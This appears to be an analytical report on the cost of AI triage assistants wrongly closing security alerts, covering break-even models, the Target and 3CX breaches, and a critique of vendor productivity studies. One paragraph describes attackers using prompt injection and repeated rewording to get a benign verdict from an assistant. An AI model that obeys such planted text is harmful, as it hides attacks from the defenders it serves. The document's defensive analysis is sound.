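A SOC can usually miss fewer attacks by investigating more alerts, or save time by investigating fewer. To choose sensibly, it has to measure both kinds of error in the same unit. In money, the expected cost of handling a batch of alerts is

expected cost = (missed attacks × loss per missed attack) + (false alarms × cost of an investigation) + cost of checking time

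The middle term is the number of hours lost, from the earlier formula, multiplied by an hourly wage. Checking time covers every verdict an analyst reviews, including the correct ones. A SOC can estimate both from its own records, but the loss per missed attack is much harder to estimate.

### When to escalate

Suppose an alert has a probability p of being an attack. Let C_FP be the cost of escalating a harmless alert instead of closing it, and C_FN the cost of closing a real attack instead of escalating it. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

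p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP, or p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

C_FP includes the analyst's time and any disruption, such as an employee who can't work because the SOC has cut off their laptop. C_FN is the part of the attack's damage that an investigation would have prevented, minus the cost of the investigation, which the SOC would have had to pay to catch the attack. If an investigation costs k and would avert a loss of L, then C_FP = k and C_FN = L − k, so the rule becomes p > k / L.

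If an investigation costs $15 and a missed attack costs $1,500, an alert is worth investigating when the chance of an attack is above 1%. That includes an alert that is 98% likely to be harmless. If a missed attack costs $150,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%. A "benign" verdict that only means "probably harmless" is therefore a poor reason to close an alert.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose showing analysts a recommendation based on this threshold. They assume that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1%, compared with 20% under the four-to-one scoring in Microsoft's trial. They tested the proposal on a public set of network traffic, using two conventional classifiers, with fixed decision rules instead of analysts.

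The paper reports that showing confidence scores without reference to costs greatly increases missed attacks. But this result largely follows from the simulation's assumption that analysts who saw such scores would escalate only above 70%. The paper's extra safety rule, which escalates uncertain alerts even below the 9.1% threshold, also has no effect in this set-up, because it applies only to alerts with a probability between 45% and 55%, which are already far above that threshold.

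The rule needs a probability that matches how often such alerts are attacks, and a language model's stated confidence may not provide one. The rule also assumes the SOC has time to investigate every alert above the threshold. If there isn't enough time, the SOC should start with the alerts that have the highest p × L per minute of work.

### An example with 10,000 alerts

The example below uses error rates close to those of Amazon's agent in its own test. Most of the other numbers are invented.

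| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | Invented |
| Attacks among them | 50 (0.5%) | Invented, each a separate attack |
| Attacks the assistant calls malicious | 97% | Amazon's agent |
| Harmless alerts it calls benign | 73% | Amazon's agent |
| Time to investigate a false alarm | 15 minutes | Invented, close to the 16 minutes timed in the university SOC |
| Time to review a benign verdict | 5 minutes | Invented |
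| Cost of an analyst's time | $60 an hour | Invented |
| Wrong benign verdicts that reviewers catch | 54% | Microsoft's trial |
| Investigations of malicious verdicts | Always reach the right answer | Simplification |

The assistant misses 1.5 attacks on average and raises about 2,690 false alarms. Investigating the false alarms takes about 670 hours and costs $40,300, or roughly $830 for each of the 48.5 attacks caught. Using the assistant is therefore better than closing every alert unread if a missed attack costs more than about $830.

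The assistant misses 3% of attacks, yet about 99.98% of its 7,265 benign verdicts are correct. Attacks are so rare that closing every alert unread would be right 99.5% of the time. Even if the assistant missed 30% of attacks, 99.8% of its benign verdicts would be correct. A vendor that reports only the percentage of benign verdicts that are correct reveals very little about how many attacks its product misses.

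Reviewing all 7,265 benign verdicts takes about 605 hours and costs about $36,300. Reviewers who catch 54% of the misses find 0.81 attacks on average, so

break-even loss = $36,300 / 0.81 ≈ $45,000

Reviewing the alerts the assistant calls benign is worth the expense if a missed attack costs more than about $45,000. Catching an attack this way costs over 50 times as much as catching one by investigating alerts the assistant calls malicious, because so few of its benign verdicts are wrong. In about 44% of batches, reviewers would spend the full 605 hours without catching an attack.

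If analysts' time is scarce, what else they could do with it matters more than what it costs. Reviewing benign verdicts takes about 750 hours per attack caught. If the SOC also has unexamined alerts with the same share of attacks, running them through the assistant and investigating the malicious verdicts would take about 14 hours per attack caught, so the SOC should do that first.

### Changing the assumptions

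The $45,000 figure is sensitive to almost every input. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Change | Review pays if a missed attack costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | $45,000 |
| A review takes 2 minutes, about as long as an email took in Microsoft's trial | $18,000 |
| A review takes 15 minutes | $135,000 |
| Reviewers catch 80% of misses | $30,000 |
| Reviewers catch 10% of misses | $242,000 |
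| The assistant catches 80% of attacks | $6,700 |
| The assistant catches 99% of attacks | $135,000 |
| 580 attacks in 10,000 alerts | $3,700 |
| 5 attacks in 10,000 alerts | $450,000 |
| Reviewers also escalate 14% of the harmless alerts | $64,000 |

The row with 580 attacks uses a rate from The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), which reports vendor data on alerts about AI use inside companies. Of those alerts, 5.8% were genuine security risks, though a risk such as an employee pasting secrets into a chatbot is not necessarily an attack.

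The basic example counts the time reviewers spend but not the false alarms they raise, so the last row adds those. Analysts in Microsoft's trial flagged 14% of the harmless emails that the agent had labelled benign. At that rate, reviewers would send about 1,020 more harmless alerts for investigation, at a cost of roughly $15,000.

Some inputs also depend on each other, such as review time and the share of misses caught. A two-minute review costs less than a five-minute one, but it is better value only if it catches more than about 22% of the misses. If rushing cut the catch rate to 10%, the break-even loss would rise to about $97,000.

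### From a missed alert to a breach

Most missed attacks probably do little harm. The attacker may have a password that no longer works, or may lose interest. A rough estimate of the loss is therefore

loss per missed attack = chance that it becomes a breach × cost of the breach

The usual source for the cost of a breach is an annual study that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts for IBM. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) puts the average at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives the overall average as $6 million, but that is IBM's figure for breaches in which attackers used AI.

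If a breach costs $4.99 million, reviewing benign verdicts in the basic example saves money when more than about 0.9% of missed attacks (1 in 111) would become breaches. For an American company the threshold is about 0.4%, because SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives an average breach cost of $11.5 million in the United States.

IBM's study can't show whether the real chance is above or below these figures, because it includes only organisations that suffered a breach. To estimate the chance, researchers would have to follow many missed attacks, including those that did no harm, which SOCs rarely learn about.

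It may be easier to judge how often such a breach would happen. Under the example's assumptions, a SOC that gets 100 alerts a day, the median in Prophet Security's survey, would miss about 5.5 attacks a year. If 0.9% of those attacks became breaches, the SOC would have one about every 20 years. Review therefore saves money if, without it, the SOC would expect a wrongly closed alert to lead to an average-sized breach more often than that. Reviewing the alerts would take about 2,200 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time analyst works.

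With 1,000 alerts a day, the same 0.9% would mean a breach every two years. That seems too frequent for most organisations, so a missed alert is probably less likely to lead to a breach in SOCs with very long queues, where many alerts concern minor events.

### How far to trust the $4.99 million

The average covers a limited range of breaches. Security Management reports that the breaches in the 2026 study each exposed between 2,590 and 115,380 records. According to its methodology, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* deliberately excludes very small and very large breaches. These exclusions make the average too high for a typical missed attack that does some damage, but they also leave out rare disasters that could account for much of the expected loss.

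The 2025 report also warns that its sampling methods "weren't scientific", so readers can't calculate margins of error. The researchers did not test whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs. Participating organisations estimated costs by marking a position on a number line instead of giving an exact amount. The researchers extrapolated the value of lost customers. IBM believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. These problems don't all bias the average in the same direction, and $4.99 million is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

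Catching an attack may also shorten a breach without preventing it. SecureWorld reports that breaches lasting under 200 days cost an average of $4.32 million in the 2026 study, compared with $5.65 million for longer ones. If catching an attack saves only that $1.33 million difference, review pays for itself only when more than 3.4% of missed attacks would become long breaches. SecureWorld attributes the difference almost entirely to speed, but complicated breaches may take longer to find and also cost more, in which case faster action by the SOC would not save the full $1.33 million.

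### Time for a second chance

A wrongly closed alert does less harm if the SOC notices the same intruder soon afterwards. Dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and their detection, gives some idea of how long that takes. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days in the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also 122 days for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences.

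IBM's study gives a much longer time to identify a breach, 183 days. That number is a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise sharply, while Mandiant's 14 days is a median, so half of its cases took longer. The two also study different breaches, since Mandiant sees cases serious enough for someone to call in outside investigators. Neither learns much about missed attacks that came to nothing.

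Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases. According to an article on longform.social, those intrusions had a median dwell time of nine days, compared with 25 days when an outsider notified the organisation. So a SOC that misses an early alert can often still find the intruder in time to limit the damage. But Mandiant (2026) found that some intruders are staying hidden longer, often on devices at the edge of the network that security tools typically don't monitor. Intruders on these devices may set off few later alerts.

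Defenders also seem to have less time to respond to some attacks. Criminals who specialise in breaking in often pass their access to another group that steals data or deploys ransomware, which locks up the victim's data until the victim pays. Kutscher reports that the median time to this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A SOC can no longer count on having several hours between a minor infection and the arrival of a more dangerous group, though the ransomware doesn't necessarily run 22 seconds later. Kutscher advises SOCs to treat routine malware alerts as signs of an imminent second intrusion. In the cost model, L is therefore higher for alerts that used to look trivial.

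The right value of L also depends on the kind of alert. Email phishing started only 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, while SecureWorld reports that phishing was the most common way in for IBM's sample. A SOC that uses the same value of L for a suspicious email and a suspicious login to its backup server will probably spend too much time on one of them.

### When the same error repeats

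Later alerts help most if the assistant's errors are independent. Suppose an intrusion sets off three alerts, and the assistant wrongly clears each one 3% of the time. If the errors are independent, it clears all three in about one intrusion in 37,000. If a fifth of its errors come from a cause that affects every alert in the intrusion, it clears all three in at least one intrusion in 167. A SOC that assumes independence could therefore underestimate how often all three alerts are cleared by a factor of more than 200.

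Several wrong verdicts could share a cause. The attacker's activity may not appear in any log the assistant can search, or an analyst may have told the assistant to treat a whole domain as harmless. The assistant may also read its own earlier verdict in the ticket history and treat it as evidence.

Another tool's mistake can have the same effect. *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports vendor data on machines that live scans found to be infected. Security software had already marked 51% of them as dealt with. The figure covers only infected machines, so it doesn't mean that half of all such labels are wrong. But an assistant that relies on the label would keep calling alerts from the mislabelled machines benign.

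Attackers can also make errors more likely. A miss rate of 3% is an average over the attacks in a test, but an attacker chooses the wording of an email, the name of a file and often the time of the attack. If the assistant judges one version malicious, the attacker can try others and reuse any that works. Kutscher reports that Mandiant's testers now practise prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to a language model in text that it will read. An assistant that investigates emails and logs is exposed to this because it reads a lot of text that attackers wrote.

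If 5 of the 50 attackers in the example know how to get a benign verdict every time, and the assistant misses 3% of the rest, it misses 6.35 attacks and the break-even loss falls from $45,000 to about $10,600. That assumes reviewers still catch 54% of the misses, which may be optimistic if the methods that fool the assistant also fool people. Attackers who learn these methods may also do the most damage, so the loss per missed attack could rise along with the number of misses.

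### Target, 2013

Two well-known breaches show how the costs of a dismissed alert can play out. Neither involved a language model.

In late 2013, attackers broke into Target's network. The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) found that they stole the financial and personal information of up to 110 million customers. Target had recently installed a $1.6 million malware detection tool from FireEye. According to Banker & Tradesman's *Target missed early alert of credit card data breach*, which cites Bloomberg Businessweek, the tool raised alerts on 30 November and 2 December. Target's monitoring team in Bangalore noticed the first alerts and notified the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act in time.

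The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Bloomberg reported that the security team had turned this function off. Target later told the Star Tribune that it had detected and evaluated a small amount of the attackers' activity. So the alert reached people who could have responded, and the failure was in what they concluded or did next.

Mintz's *Target Data Breach Price Tag* (2015) puts the cost to Target at $252 million by the end of 2014, of which insurance covered $90 million. That is about 50 times IBM's current average, even without adjusting for inflation, and IBM's method would exclude a breach of this size. If one missed attack in 10,000 led to a loss like Target's, such losses would add about $25,000 to the expected loss per missed attack, which is over half the break-even figure in the basic example.

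A prompt response to the alerts on 30 November would have prevented only part of that loss, because shoppers' cards had been exposed since 27 November. The case also looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), a post on DataBreaches.net, mentions a breach at the retailer Neiman Marcus in which staff took almost 60,000 alarms for false positives. Reuters quoted experts who found it understandable that Target's staff might have ignored the FireEye alerts.

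### 3CX, 2023

3CX sells business phone software to more than 600,000 customers. In March 2023, attackers whom the security company CrowdStrike linked to North Korea put malware into 3CX's desktop app, so customers received it from a supplier they trusted. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that SentinelOne's security software began flagging the app on 22 March. When customers raised this on 3CX's forum, moderators appeared to blame an error by SentinelOne and told them to contact SentinelOne. CrowdStrike made the compromise public a week after the first detections.

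3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later said that the company had not ignored the alerts. According to his account to The Register, which appears in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), staff had checked the app on VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus scanners. The scanners found nothing, so staff considered the SentinelOne alert a false positive. They checked again a few days later and got the same result.

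The scanners did not recognise the malware, and 3CX took that as evidence that there was none. Repeating the check added little, because the second scan could fail for the same reason as the first. Language-model agents do something similar when they give a benign verdict because a search finds nothing.

3CX had some reason to doubt the alert. Galea said that such alerts were not unusual for internet phone apps, and Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, points out that Microsoft's security software wrongly classified many links to Zoom meetings as malicious that same week. But investigating a false alarm would have taken only some engineers' time, while dismissing a real one left 3CX's customers exposed for longer. Under the escalation rule, that much potential harm would justify a proper investigation even if 3CX thought a real attack very unlikely.

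One mistaken judgement can also hide later evidence. Elastic, another security company, warned customers not to add certain alerts about the app to their exception lists. Anyone who had already done so could have silenced the next alert about the same malware. That alert might also have been delayed, since MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* records that some of the malware stayed inactive for one to four weeks.

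Far more organisations received the malware than suffered a serious intrusion. CrowdStrike saw attackers take direct control of machines in only "a small number of cases". The loss was therefore probably small for most customers, though 3CX could not have known this when it dismissed the alert.

### Breaches traced to a language model's verdict

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to trace a breach to an alert that a language model wrongly called benign. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, argues that AI verdicts need stronger evidence before an agent closes an alert, and uses the 3CX breach as the main example.

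This is only weak evidence that such breaches are rare. Agents that give verdicts are fairly new, and an intruder who benefited from a recent mistake may still be undetected. Even after a breach is discovered, investigators have to find the closed alert and work out whether the analyst relied on the assistant, and a ticket signed by the analyst may not show that. The victim has little reason to publish the answer. The public knows about the alerts at Target largely because Bloomberg reported on them and Senate staff investigated.

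In a discussion of how attackers use AI, Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". The statement does not address whether defenders' assistants closed alerts they should have escalated. IBM's count of "AI-enabled" breaches likewise concerns attackers' tools.

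## What vendor productivity studies measured and what they left out

Companies that sell assistants have run some of the largest studies of analysts who use them. In most of these studies, analysts with an assistant finished sooner and gave more correct answers. But except in Bono's phishing trial, the vendors did not report separately on cases in which the assistant was wrong, so their results can't show how often analysts catch its errors.

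### Microsoft's first Security Copilot trials

Security Copilot is Microsoft's language-model assistant for security staff. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version for the company in two trials. The first, in October 2023, had 149 participants with no particular security expertise. The second, which ended in January 2024, had 147 security professionals from a staffing agency that serves large companies. In each trial, everyone had Microsoft's standard security software, and a randomly chosen half also had Copilot.

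Participants examined two simulated attacks, one involving ransomware and the other fraud through a hijacked mailbox. They answered multiple-choice questions about the attackers' scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response, and they wrote a summary.

| Average score | Newcomers without Copilot | Newcomers with Copilot | Professionals without Copilot | Professionals with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
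| Scripts (out of 5) | 2.87 | 3.84 | 3.54 | 3.97 |
| Incident facts (out of 5) | 2.88 | 3.59 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| Response (out of 5) | 2.70 | 3.87 | 2.95 | 2.97 |
| Reported total (out of 15) | 7.15 | 9.67 | 9.07 | 9.74 |
| Key facts in the summary (out of 15) | 5.89 | 10.61 | 4.67 | 6.95 |

Professionals' total score was 7% higher with Copilot (p = 0.04), and nearly all of the gain came from the questions about scripts. The section scores don't add up to the reported totals, perhaps because Edelman and colleagues excluded different people from each score. Summing the section scores gives professionals a gain of about 4%.

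Newcomers scored 35% higher with Copilot. Some sources give 44%, which probably comes from a November 2023 draft. Edelman and colleagues later changed how they cleaned the data and revised the newcomers' results.

Copilot users were also faster after adjusting for accuracy, by 26% among newcomers and 22% among professionals. Edelman and colleagues estimated how long the group without Copilot would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy, and compared that with the time the Copilot group took. This is a reasonable way to treat people who gave up and guessed, as many newcomers without Copilot seem to have done. But it assumes that those people would have become more accurate by working longer, at the rate the statistical model predicts.

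Newcomers with Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes, but the unadjusted difference for newcomers was 5 minutes. A SOC that asks its analysts how much time an assistant saves may therefore get a very inflated estimate.

Professionals took 26% longer on the response questions with Copilot. Edelman and colleagues suggest this was because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and the task was short. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot*, a marketing summary of the trial, lists the three tasks that became faster and omits this one.

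Professionals with Copilot still lost about a third of the available points. Copilot may have caused some of those mistakes, but Edelman and colleagues did not report how often its output was wrong or what participants did when it was.

The scoring would also have missed invented facts in the summaries. A language model counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained, but Edelman and colleagues did not ask it to look for unsupported claims. A summary with ten key facts and three invented ones would have received the same content score as one with only the ten key facts. Participants could also paste in Copilot's own summary, so the score partly measures Copilot's writing.

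Both incidents were real attacks, so nobody had to decide whether an alert was malicious or benign. The trials therefore tested how well people understand an attack they already know about, a stage that comes after triage.

### The trial with IT administrators

Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, ran a similar trial for Microsoft with 181 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork. The freelancers investigated failed sign-ins and problems with company devices, but did no alert triage. With Copilot, they were 34.5% more accurate and needed 29.8% less time to reach the same accuracy.

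More than half of the accuracy gain came from written answers, which were worth only 3 of the 11 points. A language model again graded them by counting key facts. On the multiple-choice questions, Copilot users averaged 2.01 points out of 4 and the others averaged 1.80, a difference that was not statistically significant. As in the earlier trials, Bono and Xu did not score Copilot's errors separately.

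### Time to resolution in working SOCs

Laboratory tasks can't show what happens in daily work. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), also from Microsoft, uses records from organisations in normal operation. It measures mean time to resolution, the average time between opening an incident and closing it.

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among organisations that adopted Copilot with the change over the same period among those that did not. Suppose adopters' average falls from 120 minutes to 80, while the other organisations' average falls from 100 to 85. Then

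estimated effect = (80 − 120) − (85 − 100) = −25 minutes

The method assumes that without Copilot, adopters would have seen the same 15-minute fall as the other organisations. It doesn't matter that adopters were slower at the start, because the method compares how much each group changed.

That assumption may be wrong, because organisations chose whether to adopt Copilot. One that buys an assistant may also be hiring analysts or rewriting its procedures, either of which could speed up its work. Another may buy one after an unusually bad few months, when its times would probably have improved anyway. The paper acknowledges that it cannot show Copilot caused the change because of such unmeasured differences.

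In the third month after adoption, time to resolution was 30.13% lower than the comparison predicts (p = 0.0487). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the reduction from just above 0% to about 51%, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The effect was not statistically significant in the first two months, perhaps because analysts needed time to learn the tool. One result out of three barely below 0.05 is weak evidence.

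### How missed attacks lower the average

The study did not check whether analysts closed incidents correctly, and closing some of them wrongly can reduce time to resolution. For example, a team might handle 90 harmless incidents that need 20 minutes each and 10 attacks that need 300 minutes each. For simplicity, this example assumes that analysts without an assistant get them all right.

| | Harmless incidents | Recognised attacks | Attacks closed as harmless | Mean time to resolution |
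|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90 × 20 minutes | 10 × 300 minutes | None | 48 minutes |
| Assistant A speeds up all the work | 90 × 14 minutes | 10 × 210 minutes | None | 33.6 minutes (30% lower) |
| Assistant B saves no time but misleads analysts | 90 × 20 minutes | 5 × 300 minutes | 5 × 20 minutes | 34 minutes (29% lower) |

The two assistants score almost the same on this average, though analysts with assistant B miss half of the attacks. A better assistant can also make the average worse. If a SOC had been missing five of the ten attacks and the assistant helped it catch them all, its mean time to resolution would rise from 34 minutes to 48.

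The Microsoft study counted only incidents closed within 12 hours, so missed attacks could make analysts look faster. An attack that takes 30 hours to investigate is left out of the average, but the same attack counts as a quick success if an analyst closes it as harmless after 20 minutes. The study gives no evidence that analysts missed more attacks with Copilot, but its data can't rule that out.

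### Reopened incidents

*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) followed up with four other measures from working organisations: the number of alerts per incident, the chance that a SOC reopens a closed incident, the time to classify a data-leak warning, and the time to resolve conflicts between device policies. All four improved with adoption. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that the study has the same problem with self-selected adopters.

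Reopening is the closest of the four to a measure of accuracy, because a SOC may reopen an incident that it wrongly closed. Reopenings fell by 68% in the main analysis. Without Bono and colleagues' data filtering, the fall was 19% and not statistically significant (p = 0.137). This p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 39% to a rise of about 7%.

Even a reliable fall in reopenings would not show that analysts were making fewer mistakes, because a SOC reopens an incident only when it discovers the mistake. Suppose that without an assistant, analysts wrongly close ten attacks and later discover five of those mistakes. With an assistant, they wrongly close 20 but discover only two, because they trust its verdicts and seldom look again. Reopenings would fall by 60% while wrongly closed attacks doubled. To measure mistakes, a SOC would have to re-investigate a sample of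 closed incidents.

### The study of 148 analysts

The best-known study of an agent that investigates alerts is *Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security. The study tested an agent from Dropzone AI. Dropzone AI says in *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* that it commissioned the study, and elsewhere calls it "independent". The alliance's own staff analysed the data, and the alliance said in a 2025 press release that Dropzone AI had no influence on the content.

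In July and August 2025, the alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work or incident response to use the agent or to investigate by hand with Amazon's and Microsoft's standard security tools. Everyone investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to an Amazon storage bucket and one about failed logins to Microsoft accounts.

People using the agent took an average of 58 minutes on the first alert, compared with 105 by hand, and 30 minutes on the second, compared with 78. They were also more accurate, but the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) and Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) give different accuracy figures for the people who worked by hand.

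| Alert | Correct with the agent | Correct by hand, according to the alliance | Correct by hand, according to Virtualization Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon storage | 97% | 68% | 86% |
| Microsoft logins | 85% | 63% | 81% |

The alliance's figures match its headline of "22–29% more accurate", if the percentages are read as percentage points, though its press release attaches the 22 and the 29 to the opposite alerts. If the groups were about equal in size, gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the 4-point gap in Virtualization Review's figures for the login alert.

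An answer counted as accurate if the participant correctly judged whether the alert needed further action. Both alerts had already passed initial triage, and the alliance describes them as cases where people must "validate a malicious finding". If the right answer was "yes" both times, someone who always called for further action would have scored 100%, and the study would not have tested whether people recognise harmless activity.

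The alliance's and Dropzone AI's public accounts of the study don't mention any wrong conclusions by the agent. If it was right on both alerts, the results show how much a correct assistant helps analysts, and that 15% of people got the login alert wrong despite correct help. Two correct conclusions would be unsurprising even from an agent that gets one alert in five wrong, because it would have a 64% chance of getting two independent alerts right.

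The alliance also scored each investigation against seven steps that experts considered necessary. Between the first alert and the second, completeness fell by 29% among people who worked by hand and by 16% among those with the agent. The alliance attributes the difference to fatigue. But the second alert was a different kind of problem, and the agent may have been more useful for it. Giving half of each group the alerts in the opposite order would have helped separate the two explanations.

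Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in this study. By the alliance's figures, both groups reported similar confidence, at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, even though people who worked by hand were wrong far more often than people with the agent. Virtualization Review takes the similar scores as a sign that people did not rely on the agent too much, but the scores don't support that conclusion, because someone who accepts a wrong verdict can be just as sure of it as someone who has checked a right one.

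### When agreement with analysts counts as accuracy

Vendors also publish accuracy figures for the assistants alone. In 2026, CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC* advertised a "decision accuracy" of more than 98% for Charlotte AI, its triage agent. A footnote defines accuracy as the share of the agent's decisions that match those of CrowdStrike's own analysts, who monitor customers' systems as a paid service.

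These analysts are specialists, so a high rate of agreement with them is worth something. But agreement treats their mistakes as the truth. Suppose 1,000 alerts include 20 attacks, and the analysts catch 16 of them and correctly close everything else. Then three very different assistants would score as follows:

| Assistant | Attacks caught | Agreement with the analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every decision, including the four misses | 16 of 20 | 100% |
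| Gets every alert right | 20 of 20 | 99.6% |
| Calls every alert benign | 0 of 20 | 98.4% |

An assistant that copies the analysts' verdicts scores higher than a perfect one, and an assistant that finds no attacks still scores above 98%. CrowdStrike's agent surely does much better than that, and attacks may be more common among the alerts it judges. But CrowdStrike doesn't report recall alongside its agreement figure, so a buyer can't tell how many of the remaining disagreements are missed attacks and how many are false alarms.

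When CrowdStrike launched the triage agent in 2025, it said it had trained the agent on millions of decisions by the same team. An agent that learns a team's habits may also learn its blind spots, and comparing the agent with that team would not reveal them. Security Copilot has a similar feature called guided response, which recommends how to classify an incident. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes it as learning from previous investigations.

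Analysts' agreement with the assistant is even less informative if they have seen its verdict first. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts accepted 46% of the wrong benign verdicts. If their answers had been used as the ground truth, an agent with 80% recall would have appeared to have about 87%, ignoring harmless emails that analysts mistook for attacks.

CrowdStrike also advertised at the launch that the agent saves more than 40 hours of work a week. The company multiplied the number of alerts the agent handles by five minutes, its own team's estimate of the time a person needs for each one. Forty hours would be 480 alerts. CrowdStrike's analysts would disagree with the agent's verdict on up to 2% of them, or about ten a week. The calculation doesn't subtract the time someone might spend looking for those ten.

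### Two ways to establish the truth

*GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) reports two kinds of test of another Microsoft agent, with very different results. The agent searches the records around an existing incident for malicious activity that other tools missed and raises a new alert if it finds any, but it does not triage alerts.

In the first test, customers graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and marked 80.1% of them as correct. The customers were real organisations, but only 208 of the tens of thousands that have the agent, and they chose which alerts to grade. They had also read the agent's explanation of each alert. Above all, customers could grade only the alerts that the agent raised, so the 80.1% measures precision and does not show how many attacks the agent missed.

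For the second test, Freitas and Gharib took ten complex incidents and removed all the alerts about one stage of the attack, such as the initial break-in. They ran the agent on the remaining records, and Microsoft's experts judged whether it had found the hidden activity. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the agent had 97% precision and 66% recall, so it missed about a third of the hidden activity.

The customers' grades came from a version with the older GPT-4.1, so the two precision figures are not directly comparable. All ten incidents in the second test were also serious attacks, in which suspicious activity is more likely to be malicious than in an average incident. Ten incidents is a small sample, and existing tools had already detected the kind of activity that was hidden. Still, hiding known attack activity is a good way to measure recall, because the researchers know in advance what the agent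 should find. Other vendors could use the same method to test triage.

### What the gains are worth

The vendors' evidence is better than most marketing. The Security Copilot trials and the alliance's study assigned participants to groups at random, so eagerness to use AI can't explain the differences between the groups. Many of the participants were working professionals. The speed gains are also plausible, since Banstola and colleagues estimated similar time savings from their own tool in a university SOC.

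The accuracy results are the strongest part of the vendors' case. Participants in the Security Copilot trials used a real product, so the results already include the effect of any mistakes it made on those tasks. If participants still gave more correct answers with it, the help outweighed the harm on those tasks. Critics who cite only the danger of wrong advice have to explain why accuracy went up.

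A rise in average accuracy can hide the harm from wrong verdicts. The published rates in Bono's phishing trial imply that analysts who saw the agent's verdicts judged about 83% of all emails correctly, against 68% for those who worked alone. Almost all of that 15-point gain came from harmless emails. If Bono had reported only accuracy and time, as the other trials did, the agent would have looked like a clear success.

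The tasks may also have favoured the assistant. Edelman and colleagues write that their tasks were "closely linked to Copilot's capabilities" and that real work would match those capabilities less closely.

Accuracy also matters financially. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, simulated the costs and savings of using language models in a SOC, including the time analysts spend checking output and redoing work the model got wrong. Most of the simulated arrangements lost money. The profitable ones used highly accurate models through a provider's online service, with low set-up costs and little uncertainty about the savings.

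In Casoria and colleagues' model, the largest gains come from letting an accurate assistant work without human review. When uncertainty is low, full autonomy raises the investment that the best models could pay back, from about 10% of a SOC's existing operating costs to between 80% and 90%. But they assume that the quality of the final work stays at the human level. The model therefore includes the cost of errors that someone notices and corrects, but not the cost of attacks that nobody notices. This will tend to make removing review look better than it is.

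### What a buyer should ask for

A buyer who wants to know whether an assistant makes a SOC safer as well as faster needs measures that these studies mostly lack:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| The assistant's recall for each type of alert | Run it on attacks whose truth does not depend on its verdict or on the analysts who read it |
| The share of harmless alerts it calls malicious | Run it on harmless alerts from the buyer's own systems |
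| Analysts' recall when the assistant wrongly says "benign" | Compare analysts who see the wrong verdict with others who judge the same cases unaided |
| Analysts' false alarms when it wrongly says "malicious" | Make the same comparison on harmless alerts |
| Total time per alert | Include checking and correction, and report attacks and harmless alerts separately |

The vendor also has to state how many attacks it used. If an assistant catches all of 30 attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3%, the assistant would need to catch all of about 100 attacks. These attacks should resemble the buyer's own alerts, because a model can do well on one type and badly on another.

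Re-investigating a random sample of closed alerts is a fair but inefficient test. If one verdict in 470 is wrong, as in the earlier example, a sample of 500 would contain about one missed attack, far too few to estimate recall.

Analysts' recall when the assistant is wrong is the hardest of these to measure. About 100 decisions would give a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, provided they came from many analysts and covered many different errors. The assistant's real mistakes would make the test more realistic, but a good assistant makes few. One with 97% recall wrongly labels only 30 of 1,000 attacks benign, so most buyers would need to plant some errors, as in Bono's trial.

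## Ways to arrange the work so that wrong verdicts are caught

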